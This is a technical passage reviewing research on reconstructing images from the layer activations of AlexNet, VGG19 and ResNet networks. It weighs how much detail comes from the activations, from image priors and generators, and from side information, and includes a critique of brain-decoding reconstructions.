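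To check this, Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders with the same structure. An autoencoder learns to compress an image and rebuild it, so here AlexNet's weights could change too. The autoencoders reconstructed images almost perfectly from conv5, and with much less blur than before from the fully connected layers. This shows that the layers have room for more detail and that networks of this depth can learn to decode it. Dosovitskiy and Brox use the difference between these reconstructions and the earlier ones to estimate how much image information AlexNet loses because it is trained only to classify. This could be an overestimate, because an autoencoder also learns to store information in a form that its decoder can easily use, while AlexNet may hold some detail that the prediction network failed to decode.

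#### Image error by layer

The 2015 paper plots its errors in a graph, and *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* gives the figures for the upper layers. It also adds two newer networks. One trains on image error alone, like the 2015 version but with more layers. The other also tries to match the activations of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and to make its output look like a real photograph. Each cell below gives the image error first and the feature error second, in percent:

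| Method | Last pooling | fc6 | fc7 | fc8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahendran and Vedaldi's search | 71 / 19 | 80 / 19 | 82 / 16 | 84 / 9 |
| Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015 network | 35 / – | 51 / – | 56 / – | 58 / – |
| 2016 network, image error only | – | 46 / 79 | – | – |
| 2016 network, combined training | 43 / 37 | 55 / 48 | 61 / 45 | 63 / 29 |

Reconstruction quality drops most between the last pooling layer and fc6, where the 2015 network's image error rises from 35 to 51 percent. From fc6 to fc8, the error rises by only seven more points, although the number of activations falls from 4,096 to 1,000.

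A method that ignored the activations and always returned the average of all photographs would score roughly 70 percent because, as in the dot example, a random guess has about twice the squared error of the average, and so about 1.4 times the distance. The prediction from fc8 scores 58 percent, which is clearly better than the average but much closer to its score than to the zero of a perfect reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures score no better than the average at any of these layers, even though those from the last pooling layer are recognisable.

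Pixel-by-pixel error is higher when a sharp detail is in the wrong place than when it is missing. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* gives the example of black and white stripes shifted by one stripe, which have twice the error of a plain grey image.

#### Colour and position

Most surprisingly, Dosovitskiy and Brox found that colour and rough position survive up to fc8. They could also roughly reconstruct the image from the class probabilities, which AlexNet computes from fc8.

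A colour in the output may come from what the inverting network learned in training rather than from the activations. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, the 2016 version of the same study, Dosovitskiy and Brox also inverted HOG and other hand-designed encodings computed from greyscale images. Their networks often coloured the grass, sky and sea correctly because they had learned the usual colours of such things from the training photographs.

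"Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks" tested colour in AlexNet by editing a photograph of a red apple to make green and blue versions. Shape and texture stayed the same, so the inversion network could get the colour only from AlexNet's activations. It recovered all three colours correctly from fc8. AlexNet labelled the red apple a pomegranate, the green one a Granny Smith apple and the blue one a croquet ball, so colour clearly mattered for classification here.

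Dosovitskiy and Brox then reconstructed images from only the five largest fc8 activations, and again from all the others. The quality depended mainly on the many smaller values. The small probabilities for hundreds of other categories carry more information about how the picture looks than the top predictions, which identify the object.

To test how well the layers preserve position, researchers moved an object around the image and inverted the activations each time. Reconstructions from fc6 followed the object's position precisely. Those from fc8 followed it only roughly and tended to be left-right symmetrical. This symmetry would be expected if fc8 hardly distinguished a photograph from its mirror image, since the reconstruction would then average the two.

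Replacing every non-zero activation in fc6 with the same value hardly changed the reconstructions, so nearly all of the image information recovered from that layer lay in which units were active rather than how strongly they responded.

### Why the two methods seemed to disagree

Dosovitskiy and Brox described colour and position as "completely lost" in Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the higher layers, whereas Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions kept both. Both methods inverted the same network, but they solved different problems. Mahendran and Vedaldi looked for an image whose activations match the target, so that Φ(x) ≈ Φ₀. Dosovitskiy and Brox looked for a function f that recovers the original image from its activations, so that f(Φ(x)) ≈ x. If the layer were one-to-one and both methods worked perfectly, they would produce the same image. Their results differ when many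 images have nearly the same activations.

If moving a flamingo from left to right changes fc8 only slightly, the search can produce a bird on either side, or several birds, because each image has a low feature error. Training penalises the prediction network for putting the bird in the wrong place, so the network learns to use even small differences in the activations if they reliably indicate position. Mahendran and Vedaldi's pictures from fc8 still had a feature error of 9 percent, and the information about colour and position could lie within that error. The apple experiment supports this explanation because the smaller activations carried most of the recoverable detail, and they usually contribute less to a sum of squared differences.

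The early searches therefore underestimated what the fully connected layers hold. But they showed how much an image can differ from the original and still produce similar activations, which cannot be seen in the predictions. In their follow-up paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi object that a trained inverse may return an "average pre-image", which is less useful for studying that ambiguity. The average can also match the activations poorly. The 2016 network trained on image error alone had an image error of 46 percent at fc6, but a feature error of 79 percent.

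A trained inverse relies on assumptions, just as a search with an image prior does. *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) points out that the inverse's output reflects its architecture and training data as well as the activations.

Researchers still use both methods as baselines for newer networks. Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, tried them on the deepest features of ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier. Shu scored the results by structural similarity, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and gives 100 for identical images. The search scored 7.5 and the trained inverse 15.9. Shu's own method scored 41.7, but it uses derivatives computed at the original photograph, so it has more information than the activations alone.

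## How far up VGG19 can the input image be recovered?

The best-known answer comes from Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), whose paper *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* presented a way to repaint a photograph in the style of a famous painting. To show what kind of information each layer holds, they also inverted VGG19 at the first convolutional layer of every stage. These layers are conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1, which are convolutional layers 1, 3, 5, 9 and 13 in network order.

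Their search starts from white noise and lowers the squared feature error, with no penalty on the image itself. They describe the reconstructions from conv1_1, conv2_1 and conv3_1 as almost perfect. They write that "detailed pixel information is lost" at conv4_1 and conv5_1, although the objects and their arrangement remain.

Elsewhere in the paper they say more carefully that higher layers "do not constrain the exact pixel values of the reconstruction". This weaker claim rules out exact recovery but not recovery within a small tolerance, which could still preserve fine detail such as the edge of a window frame.

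Gatys and colleagues show these reconstructions for a single image and give no error figures. They also replaced VGG19's max-pooling with average pooling, which outputs the mean of each block, so a block of 7, 2, 5 and 1 gives 3.75 instead of 7. They found that this improved gradient flow and made the pictures slightly more appealing. With average pooling, backpropagation can send part of the signal to all four positions in a block instead of only one. But Simonyan and Zisserman trained VGG19's weights with max-pooling, so from conv2_1 upwards Gatys and colleagues were inverting activations that the original classifier never produces. It is hard to say whether the change made the upper layers look better or worse.

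They also seem to have read each layer after its ReLU, since their gradient formula is zero wherever a unit's output is negative. If so, their target lacked the negative values that Shirakawa and colleagues appear to have kept, and the search had less information from the same layer.

The painting method takes the photograph's content from conv4_2 and the painting's style from correlations between channels in five layers. The result keeps the layout of the scene but takes its colours and local structures from the painting. Because colour and texture can change so much, conv4_2 might seem to hold little of either, which would be further evidence that upper layers drop detail.

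The repainted picture doesn't have the photograph's conv4_2 activations, so its missing colour and texture don't show that the layer discards them. The search minimises a weighted sum of a content error and a style error, and Gatys and colleagues note that usually no image satisfies both perfectly. They weighted the style error 1,000 or 10,000 times as heavily as the content error, though the two errors are on different scales. Some of the missing colour and texture may account for the content error that remains.

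### A recovery check on three images

Shirakawa and colleagues reached higher layers of the same network in a paper from the Kamitani Lab in Kyoto, posted in 2024 and published in *Neural Networks* in 2025. They ran what they call a recovery check, inverting one layer's true activations at a time, because activations that fail it are of little use to a decoder that has to predict them from a brain scan.

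They did this in three ways, with increasingly strong assumptions about images:

| What the search adjusts | Image prior | Highest layer with reasonable recovery | Units in that layer | Receptive field (pixels across) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Total variation | About the 11th, conv4_3 | 401,408 | 100 |
| Weights and input of an untrained generator | Deep image prior | 13th, conv5_1 | 100,352 | 156 |
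| Input code of a pretrained generator | Learned from photographs | 15th, conv5_3 | 100,352 | 220 |

The 15th layer is the second-to-last convolutional layer. Shirakawa and colleagues do not recommend using a network's final outputs, because the input image is hard to recover from them.

Shirakawa and colleagues set these limits by eye, judging where recovery stopped being reasonable. The paper shows three test images, each recovered by all three methods from a selection of layers. Another viewer could easily place each limit a layer or two higher or lower, and three images are too few to tell how much the limits vary between photographs.

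Even so, the pixel search reached conv4_3, two layers above the one where Gatys and colleagues reported a loss of detail. Both findings can be right, because Gatys and colleagues meant exact pixel values, while Shirakawa and colleagues required only a reasonable likeness. The later search also used a smoothness penalty to suppress noise, and it seems to have used the negative activations too.

In the later study, the comparison between methods is more informative than the exact layer numbers. All three searches used the same activations at a given layer, so the move from conv4_3 to conv5_3 came entirely from changing the search and its assumptions. The generators may have supplied detail that the activations lacked, or they may have helped the search find an image that the activations already specified. The pixel search also stops giving reasonable pictures at about the fourth pooling layer,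 after which VGG19 has fewer activations than the image has pixel values.

Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa (2025) repeat the claim in a review from the same lab, *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation*. They conclude that one can generate images perceptually similar to the original "even from higher layers", and illustrate this with pictures that the deep image prior recovered from layers 3, 7, 11 and 15. The pictures are adapted from the earlier paper, so they add no new evidence. Layer 15 is two layers beyond the limit that the earlier paper gave for this prior, and the caption doesn't specify which of the four pictures are perceptually similar to the original.

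### Adding noise to the activations

Onoo and colleagues, from the same lab, measured how far they could disturb a photograph's activations and still recover the photograph, rather than judging by eye. The measurement is part of their argument for defining a representation by what can be recovered from it. Their paper was posted in October 2025 and appeared at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference.

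They chose 64 photographs at random from ImageNet's test images and fixed the choice before the analysis. For every photograph and each of VGG19's 16 convolutional layers, they did the following:

1. Compute the photograph's activations at the layer.
2. Add a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve, to every activation.
3. Search for an image that matches the disturbed activations, using the deep image prior.
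4. Compare the result with the photograph, and count it as recovered if the pixel correlation distance is below 0.1.

Correlation distance is one minus the correlation coefficient. It is 0 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 1 when they are unrelated. Onoo and colleagues used it to measure both the disturbance to the activations and the error in the image. They repeated the procedure at ten noise levels, chosen to give distances of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, then 0.99. A photograph's representation size at a layer is the largest disturbance from which the search still recovers the photograph.

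#### How much noise a distance of 0.7 means

A distance of 0.7 is a much larger disturbance than it may sound. Let Var(h) be the variance of the original activations and σ² the variance of the noise. The noise is unrelated to the activations, so the covariance between the original and disturbed activations is still Var(h). The variance of the disturbed activations, however, rises to Var(h) + σ². The correlation between the two sets is therefore

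Var(h) / (√Var(h) × √(Var(h) + σ²)) = 1 / √(1 + σ² / Var(h))

Setting this equal to 1 − c, where c is the desired correlation distance, gives the amount of noise to add:

σ² = Var(h) × (1 / (1 − c)² − 1)

For c = 0.7, the factor is 1/0.09 − 1 ≈ 10.1, so the noise has about ten times the variance of the activations and √10.1 ≈ 3.2 times their standard deviation. Only 9 percent of the variance in the disturbed activations still comes from the photograph.

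| Correlation distance | Standard deviation of the noise, relative to that of the activations | Share of variance from the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 81% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 4.9 | 4% |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 1% |

Onoo and colleagues still recovered photographs to within 0.1 from VGG19's lower layers at a disturbance of 0.7. They judged recovery from the lower and middle layers by eye to be near-perfect at disturbances of up to 0.8. These layers have many more units than the image has pixel values, so errors that differ at random from unit to unit can largely cancel out.

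#### Representation sizes

Onoo and colleagues tabulate the sizes for the five layers that Gatys and colleagues inverted. The figures after ± appear to be standard deviations across photographs, as they are in the paper's graphs.

| Layer | Order | Representation size | Share of photographs with a size above zero, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1_1 | 1 | 0.81 ± 0.024 | 100% |
| conv2_1 | 3 | 0.78 ± 0.046 | 100% |
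| conv3_1 | 5 | 0.73 ± 0.093 | 98% |
| conv4_1 | 9 | 0.40 ± 0.30 | 62% |
| conv5_1 | 13 | 0.11 ± 0.17 | 26% |

The last column is not in the paper but is calculated from its averages and standard deviations. For an average m and standard deviation s, the share of photographs with sizes above zero must be at least m² / (m² + s²). If the share were smaller, those photographs would need larger sizes to produce the reported average, and the standard deviation would be larger than reported. The column allows for rounding in the published figures.

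Size hardly falls between conv1_1 and conv3_1, and it varies little between photographs at those layers. At conv4_1 the average drops to 0.40 and size varies widely. For example, if half the photographs had a size of 0.7 and half had 0.1, the average and standard deviation would be exactly those in the table. Some photographs must therefore tolerate much more noise than others at this layer, and the average describes few of them well.

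The average of 0.11 at conv5_1 is even less typical. At least a quarter of the photographs were recovered within the threshold despite some added noise, but not all of them were. Given the standard deviation and a smallest nonzero size of 0.1, at least one photograph in eight must have had a size of zero. Shirakawa and colleagues put the limit for the deep image prior at this layer. The larger sample suggests that recovery from conv5_1 works for some photographs and not for others, which would be easy to miss with only three images.

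Representation size measures tolerance to noise, so it only indirectly indicates how well a layer's undisturbed activations specify the image. A layer with a size of zero may still retain the image. The search may have failed even with undisturbed activations, or it may have succeeded with those but failed at the lowest noise level.

Onoo and colleagues define size as the greatest distance at which recovery is possible, and they estimate it with noise that is independent from unit to unit. A large size therefore doesn't mean that every set of activations within that distance leads back to the same photograph. A second photograph's activations might be as close to the original's as the noisy activations are, and inverting them should return the second photograph. An equally large disturbance that changes many units in a coordinated way could also produce a very different picture.

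Onoo and colleagues suggest that large representations may explain why researchers can reconstruct images from noisy brain activity. But a decoder's errors are unlikely to be independent. Shirakawa and colleagues showed that when the training images lack variety, a decoder's predictions stay close to combinations of the patterns it learned from. The resulting errors affect many units together, so they wouldn't cancel out as random noise does.

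Onoo and colleagues found similar noise tolerance in the lower layers of DINOv2 and CLIP, two newer image models built from transformers instead of convolutional layers. However, their searches on CLIP were unstable and often returned a single flat colour.

### What a threshold of 0.1 lets through

Every representation size depends on what counts as a recovered photograph. Onoo and colleagues say they relaxed the requirement of an exact match to allow for "minor deviations due to numerical inaccuracies", and they call 0.1 a sufficiently small value. A rough calculation, which is not theirs, suggests that 0.1 allows much larger deviations.

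We can describe an image as a sum of patterns that range from coarse to fine. In an image 224 pixels wide, the coarsest pattern goes through one cycle of light and dark across the width, and the finest goes through 112, at two pixels per cycle. An octave is a doubling of the number of cycles, so the range covers log₂ 112, or about 6.8 octaves. As a rough rule, photographs have about the same variance in each octave.

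Shrinking the photograph to half its width and height and enlarging it again deletes the finest octave, with patterns of 56 to 112 cycles, and leaves the other 5.8. The blurred copy keeps 5.8/6.8 of the variance, or 85 percent. The deleted detail is uncorrelated with what remains, so the correlation between the copy and the original is the square root of the share of variance kept, √0.85 ≈ 0.92. The correlation distance is therefore about 0.08, and the half-resolution copy passes.

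| Width of the copy before enlarging | Octaves deleted | Variance kept | Correlation distance | Below 0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 1 | 85% | 0.08 | Yes |
| 91 pixels | 1.3 | 81% | 0.10 | At the limit |
| 56 pixels | 2 | 71% | 0.16 | No |

By this estimate, a picture can lose the detail in about five-sixths of its pixels before it reaches the threshold. Errors at individual pixels can also be large. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 on the 0–255 scale, which is fairly common, the half-resolution copy is off by about 23 grey levels at a typical pixel.

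Assuming equal variance in each octave probably makes the threshold look stricter than it is. The assumption implies a correlation of only about 0.8 between neighbouring pixels, but the correlation in photographs is usually higher. If a photograph has less variance in its finest octave than the rule assumes, deleting that octave changes the correlation even less. Correlation also ignores overall brightness and contrast, so a copy with every pixel value halved has a distance of zero from the original even though it is visibly darker.

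The recovered images may not be blurred. A picture with a distance of 0.01 also passes, and Onoo and colleagues describe their example pictures from lower layers as close to the originals. But a representation size of 0.81 at conv1_1 guarantees only that something like a half-resolution picture survives heavy noise. The same limit applies to the photographs that pass at conv4_1 and conv5_1, the layers where the recovery of fine detail is disputed.

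Onoo and colleagues did check other measures of image error. They plotted four of them against the amount of noise:

- PSNR puts the squared pixel error on a logarithmic scale.
- SSIM is the structural similarity score that Shu used on ResNet-50.
- LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce in a trained network.
- DISTS, also based on a network's activations, compares both structure and texture.

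They report "the same qualitative trends" with all of these as with correlation distance, so the decline with noise and depth is unlikely to be a quirk of one measure. This agreement doesn't support the choice of 0.1 as the threshold, because a curve can fall in the same way whether the images near the threshold are sharp or blurred.

PSNR wouldn't help much here, even with a threshold of its own. Like correlation, it depends mostly on the coarse patterns that make up most of a photograph's variance. The half-resolution copy in the example would have a PSNR of about 21 decibels, and a sharp picture with slightly wrong colours could have the same score. SSIM and LPIPS should be better at separating a blurred picture from a sharp one. A useful test would be to score a half-resolution copy of each photograph on both measures, and count a reconstruction as having kept fine detail only if it scores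 better than the copy.

### Misclassified photographs and random noise

Onoo and colleagues also compared representation sizes across different kinds of image, starting with eight photographs that VGG19 had labelled correctly and eight for which the correct label was not among its top five predictions. They left out ambiguous cases. The correctly labelled photographs had larger representation sizes, especially in the later layers. They take this as a sign that the measure is related to how well the network performs.

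The link may be indirect. A cluttered photograph with a lot of fine texture has more of its variance in the finest octaves, so it is harder to recover to within 0.1, and it may also be harder to classify. The two groups could differ in size because of the photographs themselves, even if correct classification had no effect. With eight photographs in each group, a few cluttered ones could account for much of the difference. Matching the groups for fine detail would help settle this.

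Onoo and colleagues then tried four noise images, with every pixel value drawn at random between 0 and 255. These had a representation size of zero at every layer. They suggest that representation size reflects the nature of an image and whether the network has learned to represent it effectively.

But the result at conv1_1 is hard to explain that way. This layer comes before any pooling and has far more units than the image has pixel values, so it very probably holds enough information to rebuild a noise image, whether or not the network learned from such images.

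The threshold is one likely reason for the zero. Neighbouring pixels in a noise image are unrelated, so averaging each 2-by-2 block leaves only a quarter of the variance. A half-resolution copy of the noise has a correlation of √0.25, or 0.5, with the original, and a distance of 0.5. The same loss of resolution gives a distance of only about 0.08 for a photograph. A search that recovered everything except the finest octave would pass easily with a photograph but fail badly with noise.

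The deep image prior may also explain the zero for noise images. Ulyanov and colleagues found that the untrained generator is slow to fit pure noise, so it may not have reproduced these images within 10,000 steps. The generator also helps with photographs by resisting the noise that Onoo and colleagues add, so they ran a control without the classifier, in which photographs had a size of 0.32. A search over raw pixels to match undisturbed conv1_1 activations could show which explanation is right for the noise images. If the search recovered them almost exactly, the layer must have preserved them, and the zero would come from the generator or the added noise.

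## How much of a recovered image comes from the prior and not from the activations?

When Shirakawa and colleagues inverted VGG19 features, stronger image priors produced convincing pictures from higher layers. Total variation worked up to conv4_3, the deep image prior up to conv5_1, and a pretrained generator up to conv5_3. This improvement can be explained in two ways, which lead to opposite conclusions about the upper layers.

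One possible explanation for the better images from a generator is that the activations hold the detail, but a weaker search fails to find it. A search over raw pixels has to set 150,528 numbers through a long chain of ReLUs and poolings, each of which blocks part of the gradient. A generator restricts the search to images with some structure. Kamitani and colleagues say that their pretrained generator improved the pictures by reducing the number of dimensions to search, which made the search more efficient. Similarly, a better search for HOG cut the feature error from 66 to 28 percent with the same encoding.

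The other explanation is that the generator supplies the detail. In an extreme case, a generator might store 1,024 photographs and be able to return only those. Ten yes-or-no facts about the input are enough to pick out one of them, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the search could return a perfectly sharp photograph even if the layer had lost everything else about the input. Real generators can produce far more pictures, but they can fill gaps in the same way, using textures of fur, leaves and skin learned in training.

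The feature error gives a first indication of which explanation is right. If a pixel search at conv5_1 stops with a large feature error and a generator search reaches a small one, the pixel search's poor picture isn't evidence that the layer lost information about the image. If both searches match the activations closely but return different pictures, the prior determines which picture each one returns.

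### Tests of where the detail comes from

**Image error** reveals detail that is sharp but wrong, if the measure is independent of the features the search tried to match. In *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025) show the problem with scoring pictures by those same features, as a brain-decoding study by Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima had done. In their reanalysis, they rebuilt pictures from CLIP features alone. CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, so its features mostly describe what a picture is about. They then tested whether each reconstruction was more similar to its target than to another test image. When similarity was measured with CLIP features, this was true about 75 percent of the time, even though the reconstructions looked very different from their targets. With pixel correlation,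 the figure was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. LPIPS and DISTS scores also need caution when the network used to compute them resembles the one under study.

Two-way comparisons are also lenient. In their earlier paper, Shirakawa and colleagues calculate the expected score when the test images fall into k equal categories and a reconstruction conveys only the category. It is 0.5/k + (1 − 1/k), or 75 percent for two categories and 95 percent for ten. A reconstruction that shows a different animal of the same kind can therefore score well, so the error has to be measured against the original image.

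But a low image error doesn't show whether correct detail came from the activations or the prior. The generator with 1,024 stored photographs would have zero error on any of them. If a generator colours grass green by default and the grass was green, the error falls even if the layer kept no colour.

**When images are unlike the generator's training data**, details that the generator fills in from habit are no longer likely to be correct. The blue apple that Dosovitskiy and Brox recovered from AlexNet passed a test of this kind. Kamitani and colleagues describe a similar case from brain decoding, where the method in *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, trained only on natural images, reconstructed artificial shapes with reasonable but imperfect accuracy. That paper also provided the generator for the VGG19 test. The approach can therefore produce pictures unlike its training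 photographs, but simple shapes contain little of the fine texture that is in dispute at conv5_3. A failure on strange images would be harder to interpret, because a generator may be unable to draw a picture even when the activations fully specify it.

Running an inversion from several random starts shows which details the activations leave undetermined. In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu inverted the deepest features of ResNet-18, an 18-layer classifier, for 16 photographs, using a search with a total variation prior from three random starts. He compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two sets of numbers in exact proportion and around 0 for unrelated ones. The activations of the recovered images had a similarity of 0.958 to the target, but the pixels had a similarity of only 0.035 to the original photograph and 0.101 to those recovered from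 the other starts. With this prior, the activations left the pixels almost entirely undetermined.

If the results agree, this test is less informative, because a prior can force agreement. In the two-pixel example, the search with a smoothness penalty ended at (2, 2) from both starting points, even though the original was (3, 1).

**Removing the network** shows what the prior can do on its own. Onoo and colleagues ran this test on the deep image prior.

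### The deep image prior without VGG19

An untrained generator resists noise, so the generator alone might have produced the noise tolerance that Onoo and colleagues measured in VGG19. As a control, they added the noise to the photograph's pixels instead of its activations and fitted the generator directly to the noisy picture, with the same optimisation settings.

The average representation size in the control was a correlation distance of 0.32 ± 0.047. This corresponds to noise with 1.08 times the standard deviation of the picture, so the generator removes a good deal of noise by itself. The sizes at conv1_1, conv2_1 and conv3_1 are much larger, at 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73, which correspond to noise with between 3.6 and 5.2 times the standard deviation of the activations. Onoo and colleagues conclude that the deep image prior alone can't explain the sizes in the lower and middle layers, and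 the control supports this conclusion for these three layers.

A rough calculation suggests that the number of units in these layers could explain most of the difference, so the layers don't necessarily encode photographs in an especially robust way. Suppose a layer held K copies of every pixel value, each with its own noise. The image that best matches all the copies matches their average, and averaging divides the noise by √K. Conv1_1 has 21.3 values for each value in the image, so it would tolerate √21.3 ≈ 4.6 times as much noise as the pixels do. That is about 5.0 times the standard deviation, or a distance of 0.80.

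| Where the noise goes | Values per input value | Size expected from plain copies | Measured size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 ± 0.047 |
| conv1_1 | 21.3 | 0.80 | 0.81 ± 0.024 |
| conv2_1 | 10.7 | 0.73 | 0.78 ± 0.046 |
| conv3_1 | 5.3 | 0.63 | 0.73 ± 0.093 |
| conv4_1 | 2.7 | 0.51 | 0.40 ± 0.30 |
| conv5_1 | 0.7 | – | 0.11 ± 0.17 |

The third column is an estimate, not a result from the paper. Real units aren't copies of pixels, and the noise levels that Onoo and colleagues tested were about 0.1 apart, so small differences mean little. Still, the three lower layers tolerate at least as much noise as the generator and plain repetition would together allow. Conv4_1 tolerates less than that on average, and its tolerance varies far more from photograph to photograph.

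We can conclude little from the control about conv4_1 and conv5_1. The average at conv4_1 is 0.08 above the control, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so many photographs probably did no better there than in the control. Conv5_1 is well below the control, but a size below 0.32 doesn't show that a layer has lost the image, because the pixels contain the whole image and they score 0.32.

The control may also be an easier task for the generator than inverting conv5_1. A noisy photograph still has a value for every pixel, and the generator only has to remove the noise. Conv5_1 has fewer values than the image, so the generator may have to supply detail that the activations don't determine. Deleting pixels instead of adding noise would be a closer comparison.

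### VGG19 without the deep image prior

In a reverse test, Onoo and colleagues kept the network and dropped the generator. They adjusted the pixels directly, starting from random values, for the same 64 photographs and all 16 convolutional layers. They describe their findings as robust to the change.

These results appear as graphs, with pictures for four of the photographs, which show dogs, a mushroom, a motorcycle and a cabbage. The table of representation sizes covers only the searches with the generator, so it has no figures from the pixel search to compare with 0.40 for conv4_1 and 0.11 for conv5_1. "Robust" could mean that the sizes barely changed, or only that they declined with depth in the same way.

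The recoveries from undisturbed activations are the most useful part of this experiment because noise does not affect them. If a pixel search with no explicit prior recovers fine detail from an upper layer, that detail must have come from the activations. A poor image would be evidence that the layer had lost detail only if the image's feature error were low.

### Realistic pictures that are wrong

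Brain decoding shows how far a strong prior can mislead. Shirakawa and colleagues applied the same recovery check to whole reconstruction methods as to VGG19's layers, giving the generator an image's true features instead of features predicted from a brain scan. This output is the best the method could produce with perfect predictions from the brain. If even that output looks unlike the original, better brain data won't help, and much of the detail in a convincing picture from a real scan probably comes from the generator.

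They tested two recent methods, StableDiffusionReconstruction by Takagi and Nishimoto and Brain-Diffuser by Ozcelik and VanRullen. Both methods make a rough image and then refine it with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. CLIP features guide the refinement. Given the true features, both methods produced pictures with the right subject but the wrong appearance. The older method from *Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity*, which matches VGG19 activations through a pretrained generator, produced images that closely resembled the originals.

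Shirakawa and colleagues then tested Brain-Diffuser's components separately. The autoencoder features, which produce the rough first image, were enough on their own to give pictures very similar to the originals. The CLIP features, passed through the diffusion model, gave pictures that differed markedly from the originals. The step that made the pictures realistic therefore seems to have made them less accurate. Because the CLIP features and the diffusion model were tested together, the result doesn't show whether the features lacked the detail or the model failed to use it.

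Two further tests show the generator's influence. In the first, people in the scanner had looked at simple geometric shapes, which differ from the pictures the generator tends to produce. The diffusion methods produced realistic pictures that bore little resemblance to the shapes. In the second, Shirakawa and colleagues took the brain data for a set of natural images and shuffled each measurement across the test images, so that the data carried no information about which image a person had seen. When they fed the shuffled data into StableDiffusionReconstruction, the results still looked convincing. They had followed the method's published procedure, which generates five pictures for each test image and keeps the one most similar to that image.

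They trace this partly to the images in that dataset, which fall into only about 40 groups, such as giraffes, aeroplanes and tennis. The training and test images largely share these groups. With so few subjects, there is a fair chance that one of five pictures resembles the target. The selection step also uses the test image, so some of the likeness comes directly from that image.

#### Why realism stopped being evidence

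Shirakawa and colleagues put the general point in terms of probability. Let R mean that a reconstruction looks realistic and T that it truthfully reflects what the person saw. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(T | R) = Pr(R | T) × Pr(T) / Pr(R)

A truthful reconstruction of a natural scene will nearly always look realistic. Before modern generators, a realistic image was hard to produce any other way, so realism was good evidence that a reconstruction was truthful. It is weaker evidence now, because diffusion models make nearly every output realistic without a matching increase in how often the outputs are truthful.

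Suppose 10 percent of a method's pictures are accurate, and all of those look realistic. If only 1 percent of the inaccurate pictures look realistic, the chance that a realistic picture is accurate is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or 92 percent. If 90 percent of the inaccurate pictures look realistic, the chance falls to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), or 11 percent. This is barely higher than the 10 percent chance that any picture from the method is accurate, even though the method is as accurate as before.

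The same argument applies to the pictures that Shirakawa and colleagues recovered from conv5_3. Their generator learned from photographs, so crisp fur in its output is weak evidence that conv5_3 preserved the fur. Individual tufts in the same positions as in the original would be much stronger evidence. Comparing two pictures by eye works well for checking a scene's layout, but few viewers would notice if a patch of fur or grass had the right texture but its strands didn't match the original.

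Kamitani and colleagues use the term "spurious reconstructions" for outputs that look convincing but don't reflect what a person saw. They add that diffusion models can produce many different pictures from the same brain data, which makes it tempting to publish only the best one.

### Side information

Unlike a prior, which is an assumption about images in general, side information describes the particular photograph and reaches the result without passing through the activations being tested. It can make a layer seem to keep far more information about the image than it does.

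Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network is an early example of a method that uses information from outside the activations it inverts. It copies the max-pooling positions from the photograph's forward run. If a block contained 7, 2, 5 and 1, max-pooling kept only the 7, and the copied position lets the method put it back in the right corner.

These positions can carry a lot of information. Each is one of four options, so it takes two bits to record. VGG19's first pooling layer has 802,816 blocks, so its positions could carry up to 1.6 million bits, compared with 1.2 million for the input image at eight bits per colour value. The real amount is smaller because positions in neighbouring blocks and channels are related, but they could still convey much of the picture's edges and texture.

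#### Shu's comparison on ResNet-50

Shu uses derivatives computed at the original photograph, which are a different kind of side information. His method runs the photograph through the network, then sends each channel's activations at the chosen layer backwards through those derivatives to the pixels. At several points on the way, a small correction rescales the signal and shifts it up or down. The method then adds up the pictures from all the channels, giving more weight to those with stronger activations. Shu trained the corrections for 10,000 steps to reproduce training photographs, but they contain no spatial filters, so they can store little about what fur or leaves look like.

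He compared this method with others on the deepest features of ResNet-50, using ImageNet photographs:

| Method | SSIM × 100 (higher is better) | LPIPS × 100 (lower is better) | Information about the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives without corrections | 4.8 | 109.5 | Activations and derivatives |
| Search with total variation | 7.5 | 99.0 | Activations |
| Trained decoder | 15.9 | 89.3 | Activations |
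| Shu's method | 41.7 | 43.0 | Activations and derivatives |

The score of 41.7 doesn't measure what the deepest activations contain, because the derivatives depend on which ReLUs were active throughout the network. ResNet-50 has more than nine million ReLUs, while its deepest features are only 100,352 numbers. About 800,000 of the ReLUs follow the first convolution, where the grid still has half the height and width of the image. Their on-off pattern is a detailed record of the photograph before most of the network's processing.

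In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu tested how much derivatives taken at the original photograph can contribute, using a second method that relies on them. He sent the deepest ResNet-18 activations of photograph A back through the derivatives taken at photograph B. The result had a pixel cosine similarity of 0.939 to B and 0.034 to A. The method averages 0.938 when the activations and derivatives come from the same photograph, so using A's activations made almost no difference to how well it reproduced B. On ViT-B/32, a transformer, the activations had more influence, but the result still followed the photograph that supplied the derivatives.

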